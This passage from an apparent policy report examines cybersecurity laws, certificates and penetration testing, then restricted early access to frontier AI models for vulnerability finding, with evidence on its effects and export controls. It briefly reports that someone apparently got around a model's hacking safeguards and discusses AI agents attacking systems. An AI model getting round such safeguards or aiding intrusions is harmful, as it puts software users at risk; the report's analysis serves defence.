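NIS2, for example, requires companies to manage the risks in buying, developing and maintaining their systems, including how they handle vulnerabilities. A company might turn this duty into a control, a specific measure such as installing urgent patches within 14 days. Its staff collect evidence that the control works, perhaps a written policy and a monthly report from the patching software. An auditor then reads the evidence and may check a few machines.

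Suppose the company has 1,000 computers. Its inventory omits 100 that everyone has forgotten, and the audit leaves out another 100 at a subsidiary the company has just bought. The report correctly shows that 95% of the other 800 were patched on time, which leaves 40 that were late. If nobody patches the 200 computers outside the report, 240 are open to attack, six times as many as the auditor can see.

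Staff may also not follow a written policy, so an auditor who reads only the policy can miss the problem. Equifax, an American credit agency, required staff to fix critical flaws within 48 hours, which is stricter than most companies' policies. In March 2017, a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a popular web software package, became public. The security team passed on the instruction to patch, but nobody patched one vulnerable system, and a scan failed to find it. Hackers got in through that system two months later and stole data on about 148 million people, according to a 2018 report by a committee of the US House of Representatives.

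Audits also go out of date. The American retailer Target passed its assessment under the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013, and hackers began stealing card details from its tills that November.

Preparing for an audit can also take time away from improving security. A team with one free week beforehand may update the documents about an old server instead of replacing it, because the auditor will see the documents but may never look at the server. Some certificates mainly cover how an organisation manages risk, so it can earn one despite gaps in its basic defences. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the UK government commissioned, includes 53 organisations that held ISO 27001, an international standard of this kind, but not Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said that they met only some of the basic controls in Cyber Essentials.

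### The main laws and their status

| Law | Who has to comply | Status in early December 2026 | What regulators or assessors look at |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU) | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in critical sectors | Applies through national laws, some of them late | How the organisation manages its risks |
| DORA (EU) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Has applied since January 2025 | How the firm manages its IT risks, with live attack tests at selected firms |
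| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers and sellers of hardware and software | Mostly applies from 11 December 2027 | The product and how its maker handles flaws |
| NIS Regulations (UK) | Operators of essential services and some digital providers | In force | How the operator manages its risks |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | Would add managed service providers (companies that run other firms' IT) and data centres | Still before Parliament | As above, with wider reporting duties |

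NIS2 is a directive, so it binds companies only through each member state's own law. States had to apply it from 18 October 2024. Portugal's law came into force on 3 April 2026, more than 17 months late, according to *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation* (Galvão, Coelho and Campos, 2026). NIS2 divides companies into "essential" and "important" entities. Regulators can check essential entities at any time, but they normally investigate important ones only after a sign that something is wrong. Most small firms fall outside the directive.

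Because the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is a regulation, it applied directly in every member state from the same day. It gives financial firms more detailed rules than NIS2 does, and it lets EU supervisors oversee technology suppliers that many of these firms depend on, such as large cloud companies. Without that power, a bank could pass an audit while most of its systems ran on machines its supervisor had never examined.

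The UK's NIS Regulations cover energy, health, transport, drinking water, digital infrastructure and some digital services. A minister told Parliament that they had "fallen out of date", according to Westminster Brief. To update them, the government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025. The bill's explanatory notes (UK Parliament, 2025) list new clauses on fines, enforcement and regulators' powers to demand information.

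Under the Bill, organisations would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The reports would go to both the regulator and the NCSC. An intrusion could count even if it had not yet interrupted any service. Managed service providers, data centres and some digital services would also have to identify and notify customers the incident had probably harmed. Like recipients of vulnerability notifications, these customers may doubt that the notices are real. In a survey of 1,000 UK adults for Exclaimer, a company that sells email software, 46% said they had questioned whether a message they received was genuine.

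On 19 October the government added an amendment on AI to the Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, but the details depend on later legislation and consultation. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Bill returns to the Lords on 7 December.

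A House of Lords committee found the Bill's scope "limited" and urged ministers to give regulators enough resources to enforce it (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The Bill excludes most of the public sector. A senior official in the government's cyber unit told the committee that government and the public sector had "extremely low levels of resilience". The Bill would therefore leave out many of the bodies that most need to improve, although the government scans 6,000 of them through its Vulnerability Monitoring Service.

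In July the government also launched a voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge. Companies that sign it promise to make cyber security a board responsibility, join the NCSC's Early Warning service and require Cyber Essentials across their supply chains. The number of signatories rose from 60 at the launch to more than 140 by September, according to DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026). SC Media's *UK government launches Cyber Resilience Pledge with M&S and Capita signing up* (2026) points out that the pledge has no enforcement mechanism. The outsourcing company Capita signed despite recent data breaches and a large fine, and only its suppliers' certificates will show whether it keeps its promise to require Cyber Essentials.

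### What Cyber Essentials achieves

Cyber Essentials is the easiest of these schemes to evaluate because organisations that have the certificate can be compared with those that don't. It covers five areas: firewalls, secure settings, user accounts, protection against malware, and security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire, a board member signs it, and an assessor reviews it. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent tests on a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates expire after a year.

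A 2015 study by Such and colleagues at Lancaster University found that the five Cyber Essentials controls would mitigate 99% of the vulnerabilities they examined, all of which an attacker could exploit over the internet. Without the controls, none would have been mitigated. They returned to the question in a 2019 journal article, *Basic Cyber Hygiene*. The researchers assessed what the controls would do against each flaw and did not count break-ins at companies over time, so the 99% describes a company that applies every control everywhere. The figure also dates from a time when attackers moved more slowly. Cyber Essentials gives companies 14 days to install urgent updates, far longer than attackers needed on average to exploit a flaw in 2026.

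According to the NCSC's 2023 annual review, organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer insurance claims in 2022 than others with the same policy. A year later the NCSC put the figure at 92%, using data from the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification.

Organisations that choose to certify may be more careful than others, but to explain all of the 92% reduction in the later data, they would need to be 12.5 times less likely to make a claim even without the certificate. If they were half as likely as others to claim without it, the controls would still account for a 60% reduction in the 2022 data and an 84% reduction in the later data.

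Differences in who holds the insurance could also widen the gap. A firm that gets cover free with its certificate may forget it has any, while a firm that pays for a policy will remember it and may have bought it because it expected to need it. The true effect is therefore probably smaller than 92%, but it is unlikely to be close to zero.

Organisations seem to get certified only partly out of caution. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. The most common main reason for certifying was that a government contract required it (35%). Certificate holders also said they would very likely have put the controls in place anyway, which would mean the certificate added little. But those guesses are unreliable, because some holders said in interviews that certification had exposed weaknesses they hadn't known about.

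The survey's most reassuring results are weak evidence for the same reason. Most certificate holders (82%) were confident that the controls protected them, but the organisations that had never been certified were similarly confident in their own security. The two groups differed more in their concern about a successful attack, which certificate holders rated at 5.8 on a scale of 0 to 10 and the others at 3.7.

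The evidence is weaker for requiring certificates from suppliers, which the government's pledge asks companies to do. In a 2024 speech published by the UK government, the cyber security minister said that organisations that require them had fewer incidents involving third parties. In the evaluation published the same day, only 8% of certificate holders had noticed a reduction in incidents since they began using the scheme to manage supplier risk, and 57% said it was too hard to tell. The NCSC cites a firm that required certification across its large supply chain and saw incidents fall by about 80%. That result is encouraging, but it comes from a single company that agreed to be a success story, so it does not show what usually happens.

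A randomised trial could settle much of this. The government could offer small firms free insurance and pay for a random half of them to get certified. If 2% of the uncertified firms made a claim each year and certification cut that rate by 60%, about 1,500 firms in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference within a year.

Cyber Essentials still reaches very few organisations. According to The Record, just over 31,000 held a certificate in early 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible. In the year to June 2026, DSIT counted 61,430 new certificates, 46,245 basic and 15,185 Plus. Because a firm needs the basic certificate before getting the Plus, the number of certified organisations is probably closer to 46,000, still just under 1% of the more than 5 million eligible.

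Some organisations also drop out of security standards. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) follows medium and large businesses and richer charities from year to year. The share of businesses that said they adhered to Cyber Essentials rose from 23% to 30%. But between two interviews with the same organisations, 31% gained at least one of the main security standards and 20% lost theirs. Organisations that had suffered an incident with real consequences were more likely to improve on all five controls, while incidents without consequences made no clear difference.

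### When security becomes mandatory

Most certified organisations chose to get the certificate or wanted a contract that required it. A legal duty also reaches organisations that would rather do nothing, and they may do the minimum. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) studied security spending and data breaches at American health care organisations. Those that had invested before a breach had lower failure rates than those that invested after one, but the benefit was smaller when outside pressure, such as regulation, had prompted the investment. Regulation may still have helped, since some organisations would have spent nothing without it, and a less effective investment can be better than none.

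Researchers have not yet measured whether NIS2 leads to fewer break-ins. A study by Galvão and colleagues, published in November 2026, shows why this is difficult. They worked with the IT department of Celbi, a Portuguese pulp mill that had asked the researchers' university for help preparing for the directive. One of the researchers works for Celbi's parent company, Altri. They identified 29 of the directive's explanatory paragraphs and 18 provisions in its articles that mattered to the mill, and compared these with its existing practices. They found ten areas that needed work and wrote 13 documents, including a glossary, a guide to secure software development, a list of good practices for dealing with suppliers and a summary of reporting duties.

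Some of this work could well improve security. Celbi's staff develop their own software, and secure development was the only area they rated a high priority. The guide on device settings directs them to checklists for closing gaps that default settings leave open, but somebody still has to change the settings. Galvão and colleagues collected no data on the mill's security, audit results or incidents before and after the project, and they say the effect on these is unknown. The 13 documents alone are therefore not evidence that security improved.

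A firm's security can also be better than its paperwork suggests. In another case study that Galvão and colleagues describe, two Belgian makers of medical supplies rated their own security measures, and both scored higher on carrying them out than on documenting them. An audit that relied on documents would have underrated both firms, and they would have had to spend time writing down things they already did. Written records help keep a measure from being lost when the only technician who knows it leaves, but for a small firm, writing them may mean less time for patching.

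### Do AI agents make product certificates worthless?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates products, from cameras and routers to software, before they go on sale. The maker has to assess the risks, fix flaws throughout a support period and provide updates. Based on the risk assessment, the product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on the market. For most products the maker can assess compliance itself, and it has to repeat that assessment only after a "substantial modification". Since September 2026, makers have also had to report flaws that attackers are using.

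Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, argues that AI agents undermine this arrangement. He says the Act's drafters assumed that finding flaws takes skilled people a lot of time, that a maker can know a product's exploitable flaws when it goes on sale, that attacks are rare enough to notice, and that patches arrive before most attackers do. The European Commission proposed the Act on 15 September 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

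He expects part of the Act to cope if AI finds far more flaws than a company can fix, because the company can still comply by fixing the most dangerous ones first and documenting its reasons. He thinks the certificate is the problem. Suppose a camera goes on sale with no known flaws. A week later somebody pays about $100 to have an AI agent search its software, and the agent finds a flaw that was there all along. Because nobody has changed the camera, the Act does not require a new assessment, and the camera keeps its CE mark (the symbol showing that a product meets EU rules) even though attackers can now break into it.

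Mayoral-Vilches takes his evidence on speed from the same tracking website that IAPS used. IAPS reported the average time to exploit, which was 23 days in 2025. He emphasises the median, which fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. At least half of the exploited flaws therefore had a working exploit no later than the day they became public, so a patch that arrives on schedule is too late for them. He acknowledges that most of the fall came before capable AI agents existed. When he checked the trend against the EU's own vulnerability database, 99.8% of the exploited flaws in it came from CISA's KEV catalogue, so it was hardly a second source.

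Mayoral-Vilches also doubts that makers can tell which flaws to fix first. Attackers tended to exploit flaws with high scores on EPSS, a widely used forecast of exploitation, slightly later than those with low scores. Of the flaws exploited within a day, 42% had scored below 10%. But the correlation is weak (0.15). EPSS is useful if it separates flaws that attackers exploit from the far larger number they ignore, and this sample can't test that because it contains only exploited flaws.

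The article also argues for technology that Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics, makes. He proposes that an AI agent continuously check and defend each product, and he tested this with the company's Robot Immune System on a humanoid robot and a robotic lawn mower. An attacking AI agent achieved 79% of its objectives against the unprotected humanoid and 14% against the protected one. For the mower, the figures were 75% and 8%.

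These results support his conclusion less strongly than they seem to. The experiment compared robots that had a firewall, tighter settings and the AI defender with robots that had no protection, so it can't show how much the AI contributed. The robots were also poor examples of certified products that became insecure later. The humanoid used the same built-in encryption keys as every other robot of its model, and the mower had a service that anyone could use without logging in. The Act already requires secure default settings and protection against unauthorised access, so a competent assessor would probably have failed both.

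In an earlier competition between AI agents that Mayoral-Vilches cites, defenders patched 54% of the flaws while attackers got in through 28%. But the difference was no longer statistically significant when defenders also had to keep their systems running and stop every intrusion. He concedes that a defending agent gives attackers another target, that a person would need to supervise it, and that compulsory AI defence would cost small makers money.

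He has a stake in the argument, but its core holds up, because AISI's results later in the year made cheap searches for flaws look even more plausible than his own figures did. That does not make the certificate useless. It was never a guarantee that a product had no undiscovered flaws. The maker must keep fixing flaws throughout the support period, so it will have to deal with the camera's flaw when it comes to light, regardless of the certificate.

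Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that certificates also help buyers. A shopper comparing two cameras cannot see which has safer software, so if nothing else distinguishes them, the cheaper one sells and careful makers have no reason to spend more on security. Economists call this a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. Among holders of Cyber Essentials certificates, 61% told Pye Tait Consulting that they were more likely to choose a certified supplier, which suggests that buyers do use such signals.

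Letting certificates expire would be better than abolishing them. Cyber Essentials certificates last a year, and the government reviews the controls every 12 months, so the scheme can take account of stronger attackers. Mayoral-Vilches similarly proposes assessing products against an official, regularly updated description of what attackers can do. This may be his most useful suggestion, because any competent test laboratory could apply it without installing a defensive agent in every product. A sudden advance like the one in 2026 would then be a reason to retest the products that would do the most harm if hacked.

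### Testing by attacking

An examiner can also try to break in instead of reviewing documents. A threat-led penetration test is an authorised attack on an organisation's live systems that imitates real adversaries. The Bank of England introduced these tests for British financial firms in 2014 through a scheme called CBEST. The European Central Bank followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU, a common method that national authorities can adopt. Since January 2025, DORA has required financial firms selected by supervisors to undergo a test at least every three years.

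Under TIBER-EU, specialists first study who is likely to attack a bank and how. Hired hackers then use those methods against the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. Only a few people at the bank know about the test, so its security team responds as it would to a real intruder. Afterwards the attackers and defenders go through the attack together, and the bank agrees a plan to fix the weaknesses. Unlike AISI's Zero Energy range, the test includes people watching for the attack and responding to it.

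| Check | What the examiner sees | How often | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Essentials | The organisation's answers to a questionnaire | Every year | Wrong answers; changes during the year |
| Cyber Essentials Plus | Tests on a sample of systems | Every year | Systems outside the sample; changes during the year |
| Cyber Resilience Act assessment | The product and the maker's processes | Before sale and after a substantial modification | Flaws that nobody has found yet |
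| Threat-led penetration test | Whether skilled attackers get in and whether anyone notices | At least every three years under DORA | Routes the attackers did not try; later changes |

Tests by hired attackers are hard to satisfy with paperwork, and they find problems even at heavily regulated firms. The Bank of England's public summaries of its CBEST tests often report basic weaknesses such as missing patches and weak passwords. The tested firms had security policies and auditors, but the auditors had missed these weaknesses or nobody had fixed them.

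But a town council could not afford to hire skilled attackers for three months, and even for a bank, three years between tests is a long time. A bank that passed its test in early 2025 may not face another until early 2028. Within that gap, the best AI models went from failing AISI's easier network to breaking into Zero Energy. DORA allows supervisors to demand more frequent tests, which is the obvious response to a sudden advance in AI hacking.

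AI could also make some tests cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy cost $168, so a company could run a similar one every month against a copy of its network. This would not show whether its staff notice intruders, and the copy would have to include the forgotten machines that make the real network vulnerable. The testers would also need a model without the usual cyber safeguards, and AI companies give such models only to approved users.

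### Rules that change systems

The laws and certificates that seem most likely to improve security require something an outsider can observe. A company can satisfy a duty to "have a process for managing vulnerabilities" by writing one down, whereas a rule about the condition of its machines requires it to change the machines. The examples below are not quotations from any law.

| A document can satisfy this | Only a working system can satisfy this |
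|---|---|
| Have a patching policy | Leave no internet-facing system with a known exploited flaw for more than three days |
| Assess the security of suppliers | Block any supplier who tries to log in without a second factor |
| Have a recovery plan | Restore the payroll system from backup within a day, with a witness |
| Keep an inventory of systems | Explain every address that an outside scan finds |

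The last row covers the 100 forgotten computers in the earlier example, or at least those reachable from the internet. An auditor who starts from the company's own inventory will never count a forgotten machine as late, but one who starts from an outside scan will ask about it. NIS2 already allows national CERTs to carry out such scans without being asked, so regulators would not have to build their own scanners. They would need the CERT to share its results, though, and companies might then tell the CERT less. A regulator could avoid this by paying for separate scans.

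If finding a weakness leads to a fine, a company's staff have a reason not to look for weaknesses or to record what they find. Supervisors of threat-led tests expect the bank to fix weaknesses on an agreed timetable. A penalty makes more sense for a company that knew about a serious weakness and left it open past the deadline. Regulators need enough technical staff to judge whether a fix is real, so the Lords committee's concern about resources matters as much as the size of the fines.

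Observable rules also lead companies to concentrate on whatever the examiner measures. If a regulator scans only internet-facing systems, a hospital may update its website promptly but not test the backups it would need after an attack. No list of observable conditions will cover everything that can go wrong at both a hospital and a pulp mill, so general duties to manage risk are still useful. They also let a regulator act against a danger nobody foresaw when the list was written. Observable rules are best kept for the few weaknesses attackers use most, and regulators should revise them whenever tests like AISI's show that attackers can do more.

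## Giving defenders early access to the strongest models

Certificates, rules and deadlines mostly deal with flaws that somebody has already found. The developer of a powerful AI model can act earlier through differential access, which lets defenders use the model to search for flaws before attackers have an equally good tool.

The developer first withholds the model from general release and gives access to a few organisations, preferably ones whose software many others depend on and whose own security is good enough to keep the model from leaking. These organisations search their code, fix the flaws they find and report flaws in other people's code to the maintainers. Later the developer widens access, either because it has built safeguards that block attackers' requests or because rival models have made the restriction pointless.

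Suppose the maker of a firewall gets the model in April, finds a serious flaw in its product and releases a patch in May. A customer who installs the patch in June is safe from an attacker who uses that flaw in September, but one who never installs it may be worse off than before, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven other organisations, all American: the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chip and network equipment makers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source organisations. Some partners had already been using Claude Mythos Preview for several weeks.

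By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic acknowledged that checking and fixing the flaws had become slower than finding them. The internet services company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, about 400 of them serious.

The programme at first limited what members could tell others about their findings. Anthropic changed the rule in May, amid complaints that smaller organisations would lose out, according to Quartz (2026). Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, had written to the company that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others".

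On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, in more than 15 countries, adding sectors such as power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times named 14 of the countries, including Japan, India, Germany and New Zealand but not the UK, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Some British financial institutions were reportedly frustrated that they could not get access (CX Today).

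In August Anthropic began to widen access differently, by giving customers the model's results without direct access to the model. Business customers can have the newer Claude Mythos 5 scan their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they cannot ask it to write an exploit. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) also announced $35 million in credits for open-source security. This method could reach many more organisations, but it relies on customers scanning only code they own, because a description of a flaw in a popular open-source program would also help an attacker.

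Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, and Glasswing's members are moving into the one called Specialized Access.

### What early access achieved

The best evidence on the programme comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026). Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, collected all 176,384 flaws published with a CVE number (the standard public identifier) between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 that appeared only in China's national database, and identified whose products each flaw affected. He then compared 13 firms with early access (the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms over the six months before and the six months after the launch.

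Mosk chose Chinese firms for the comparison group because Anthropic has barred companies under Chinese control from all its models since September 2025. Anthropic did not name the organisations it admitted in June, so an American or European firm in the group might have had the model without Mosk knowing. Chinese firms also make similar products, such as phones, routers and operating systems.

The comparison is valid only if disclosures by both groups would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing. Chinese law requires vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts sharing details abroad. If China had tightened these rules in April, Chinese disclosures would have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI. Mosk found no sign of that, and when he reran the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, he found no effect.

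| Outcome | Compared with | Change after access |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | Chinese firms | Up about 120%, or 36 per firm each month |
| High-impact flaws disclosed | Chinese firms | Up about 150% |
| Flaws disclosed, up to May only | 26 large non-Chinese firms | Up about 40% |
| Time vendors took to fix reported flaws | Other non-Chinese vendors | No slower |
| Share exploited within a month | Chinese firms | Down 0.9 points, from 1.4% |
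| Number exploited within three months | 26 large non-Chinese firms | No clear change |

The firms do not seem to have been clearing a backlog. The median time between reserving a number for a flaw and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. Flaws credited to the firms' own staff rose from about 4 to 32 per firm each month.

The standard error on the 120% estimate implies a range from about 46% to 228%, and the 40% estimate is consistent with no effect. The 40% may be lower partly because Mosk had to stop that comparison in May, before the programme expanded, and the effect against Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months than later. But the large non-Chinese firms, unlike the Chinese ones, could use the best public American models. The 40% is therefore a better guide to how much Mythos Preview adds to the tools most Western defenders can already buy.

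Mosk tested whether the surge had overwhelmed vendors using 658 flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to vendors. His estimates rule out a slowdown in fixes of more than about 13%. Linux distributions also passed on fixes as fast as before, with a median of one day. But he could measure only flaws that vendors had fixed and disclosed. The extra disclosures come to about 470 a month across the 13 firms, far fewer than the 10,000 serious flaws that Anthropic and its partners had found by May. So delays may be building up where outsiders cannot see them.

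The fall in the share of flaws that attackers exploited does not by itself show that any attacks were prevented. Before the launch, the 13 firms disclosed about 340 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them, or 1.9%, within three months. If disclosures rise by two thirds to about 570 and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls to 1.1%. Mosk found roughly this pattern. He calls the fall in the share suggestive, and his counts rule out a doubling of exploited flaws but not a moderate change in either direction. The result is still mildly reassuring because it gives no sign that attackers took advantage of the extra disclosures.

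Outside researchers, many of whom earn rewards for reporting flaws, did not have the model, and Mosk followed 7,237 of them. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than researchers without that history, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. They were no more likely to stop work. Some of the programme's benefit may therefore have reached companies outside it, although part of the decline may have begun before the launch. New researchers also kept joining, and total outside reports to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled.

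The study's main limit for a national cyber agency is that Mosk can show vendors such as Microsoft or Cisco published more patches, but not that organisations such as hospitals installed them. The study also covers only six months, and Anthropic did not choose the firms at random. The firms received credits and technical help along with the model, so his estimates reflect the whole programme, not just the model.

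Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. In July, Epoch reported a spike in serious flaws disclosed by 21 large technology firms, and Mosk cites this spike as consistent with his results. Both findings can be right if some of the spike came from firms searching harder, which they could also have done with a weaker model. However, Mozilla found 271 flaws in one version of Firefox with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

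In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. He called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic withheld details while almost nothing had been patched. He was right about patching at the time, since maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported by late May. But most of those reports were recent, and according to Mosk's figures, which do not rely on Anthropic's claims, the firms with access later published many more fixes.

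### Which agencies had access

Few public bodies appear by name in the reports on access.

| Body | Reported access in 2026 |
|---|---|
| UK's AISI | Tested Mythos Preview in April, and a later version |
| US government | Member of Glasswing; also tested its own classified systems with Mythos |
| NATO | Reported to have received access in June |
| ENISA | Named as a recipient in June, cut off that month, and given Mythos 5 in September |

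In the American test, the model found flaws in classified systems, according to an official quoted in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026).

Reports differ on when ENISA got access to Mythos. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that ENISA and NATO had received access. Later coverage says ENISA was promised access but got it three months late, a delay that Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counts from the day selected partners first got the model. On 10 September, a European Commission spokesman confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI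 model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not access (Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026)).

### The June order

ENISA had to wait partly because of an American order. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its new model that blocks most hacking requests, to the public and kept Mythos 5 for approved users. Three days later the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including foreigners working in the United States. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody. Reports suggested that somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards.

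Some early partners kept the older Mythos Preview, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, which specializes in industrial security. Constantin (2026) observes in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the export rule, rather than merit, decided who kept it.

On 26 June a second letter allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, which was otherwise available only to approved American institutions. Fable became available abroad again on 1 July, 19 days after the order, with tighter safeguards.

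Woodward and Rogoyski note that companies' continuity plans had not prepared them for this, because the supplier had not failed and could not legally restore the service. The French president responded that European governments could not rely on a model that someone else could turn off from one day to the next.

If an agency loses access to a foreign model, the harm depends on what it used the model for. Flaws it has already fixed in a tax system's code stay fixed, but if it also used the model to monitor the system's network for intruders, that monitoring stops. Agencies that depend on foreign models can reduce this risk by using them mainly for tasks they can finish, such as searching code for flaws, and by keeping a backup ready for continuous work.

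### What an agency can do

An agency can first ask for its own access. It would learn what attackers will soon be able to do, and it could search for vulnerabilities in government code that no company in the programme maintains. But the model's developer may then see that code. *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a commentary by Aybars Tuncdogan for the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that a supplier's staff, data handling and future owners would become national security questions. He suggests a British-controlled platform that sends ordinary work to the best commercial model and sensitive work to models running on machines in the UK.

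Operators of critical infrastructure, such as water companies, will usually need help to get access. Anthropic requires programme members to meet security standards, which a small utility might fail. The agency could help the utility meet them, or arrange for a company that already has access to scan the utility's code. In August Anthropic said it was expanding the programme with the US government, focusing on critical infrastructure operators. Other governments have good reason to seek a similar arrangement.

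An agency can also advise on who gets access, because it knows which obscure suppliers a country depends on. For example, one company's software might run every pharmacy in a country of five million people. An attack on it could stop all prescriptions there, but would affect far fewer than the 100 million people in Anthropic's estimate for most partners. A foreign developer would probably not have heard of the company, but the national agency should have it on a list. Without such advice, access depends more on persistence. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access by June, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

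Testing a model before release gives an agency a say while the developer can still change its plans. The UK can do this through AISI. In the United States, an executive order signed in June, which CyberScoop described as scaled back, set up a standing process for the government to review frontier models before release. In April, Ireland's NCSC called for developers to involve national CSIRTs, but a CSIRT without its own testers can do little with early notice beyond preparing warnings.

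Finally, an agency can ask for time to patch. If open-weight models lag by the estimated four to seven months, they would match Mythos Preview between 7 August and 7 November. Serious open-source flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Before the programme began, the Glasswing vendors typically took about 109 days to patch the flaws in Mosk's sample. Organisations took a median of 43 days to fix listed flaws. Adding this to each patch time gives a total of 57 days in the fast case and 152 in the slow case.

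| Access from | Days until open models catch up | Fast case (57 days) | Slow case (152 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 122 to 214 | In time | In time if the lag is five months or more |
| 2 June | 66 to 158 | In time | In time only if the lag is about seven months |
| 10 September | 0 to 58 | In time only if the lag is about seven months | Too late |

The table optimistically assumes that defenders find the flaw on their first day. An agency that can win only one concession should therefore ask to start on the same day as the launch partners, since a longer embargo helps only organisations already in the programme.

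### Is restricted release worth it?

Differential access looks better than either releasing a model to everyone or withholding it, even if Mosk's larger estimates turn out to be too high. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers would have received it on the same day as defenders, and the company said that nobody yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. If it had kept the model to itself, software makers would have lost the months they used to find thousands of flaws, while its rivals caught up anyway.

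The programme favoured large American firms, but this is less unfair because their customers around the world also benefit. A Portuguese clinic that runs Windows, for example, gets Microsoft's patch too. The programme doesn't help the clinic with software that no member makes, such as a locally written booking system, or with mistakes in how its own network is set up. Mosk found that outside researchers moved to other firms' code, which suggests some benefit for software outside the programme, but probably not for a booking system that no researcher has heard of.

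The lead was also short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and it succeeded on AISI's 32-step network as often as the April version of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 had safeguards, so attackers did not simply gain the same ability. In July, less than four months after Glasswing began, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 finished that network once in ten attempts. It remained far behind at writing exploits, never gaining full control on the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, while the best closed models did so on about 20. Defenders of difficult, well-protected software may therefore have kept their lead longer than defenders of badly run office networks, which weaker models could already attack.

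Dependence on foreign suppliers is the hardest objection to answer. ENISA had models from two companies by September, which protects it against one company's decision but not against an order from Washington covering both. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States could deny others GPS in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China each paid for their own system. Few countries could do the same with frontier AI, because the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for building and running it.

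Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that other states negotiate guarantees of access, run models on machines they control, pool resources with their neighbours and keep open-weight models in reserve. A guarantee would have to come from the American government, since no promise by Anthropic could have overridden the June order. An open-weight model is weaker, but nobody can switch off a copy that an agency has already downloaded, even if China stopped its companies from publishing new ones. Twice a year, agencies could run their copy and the best closed model on the same code to learn which flaws they would miss if they had to rely on the open-weight model.

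## Handling the surge of newly found flaws

A flaw that a model finds stays dangerous until someone confirms it, the software's maker fixes it and owners install the fix. In 2026 AI sped up finding flaws much more than it sped up these later steps, so work piled up at nearly every stage.

### From a finding to an installed fix

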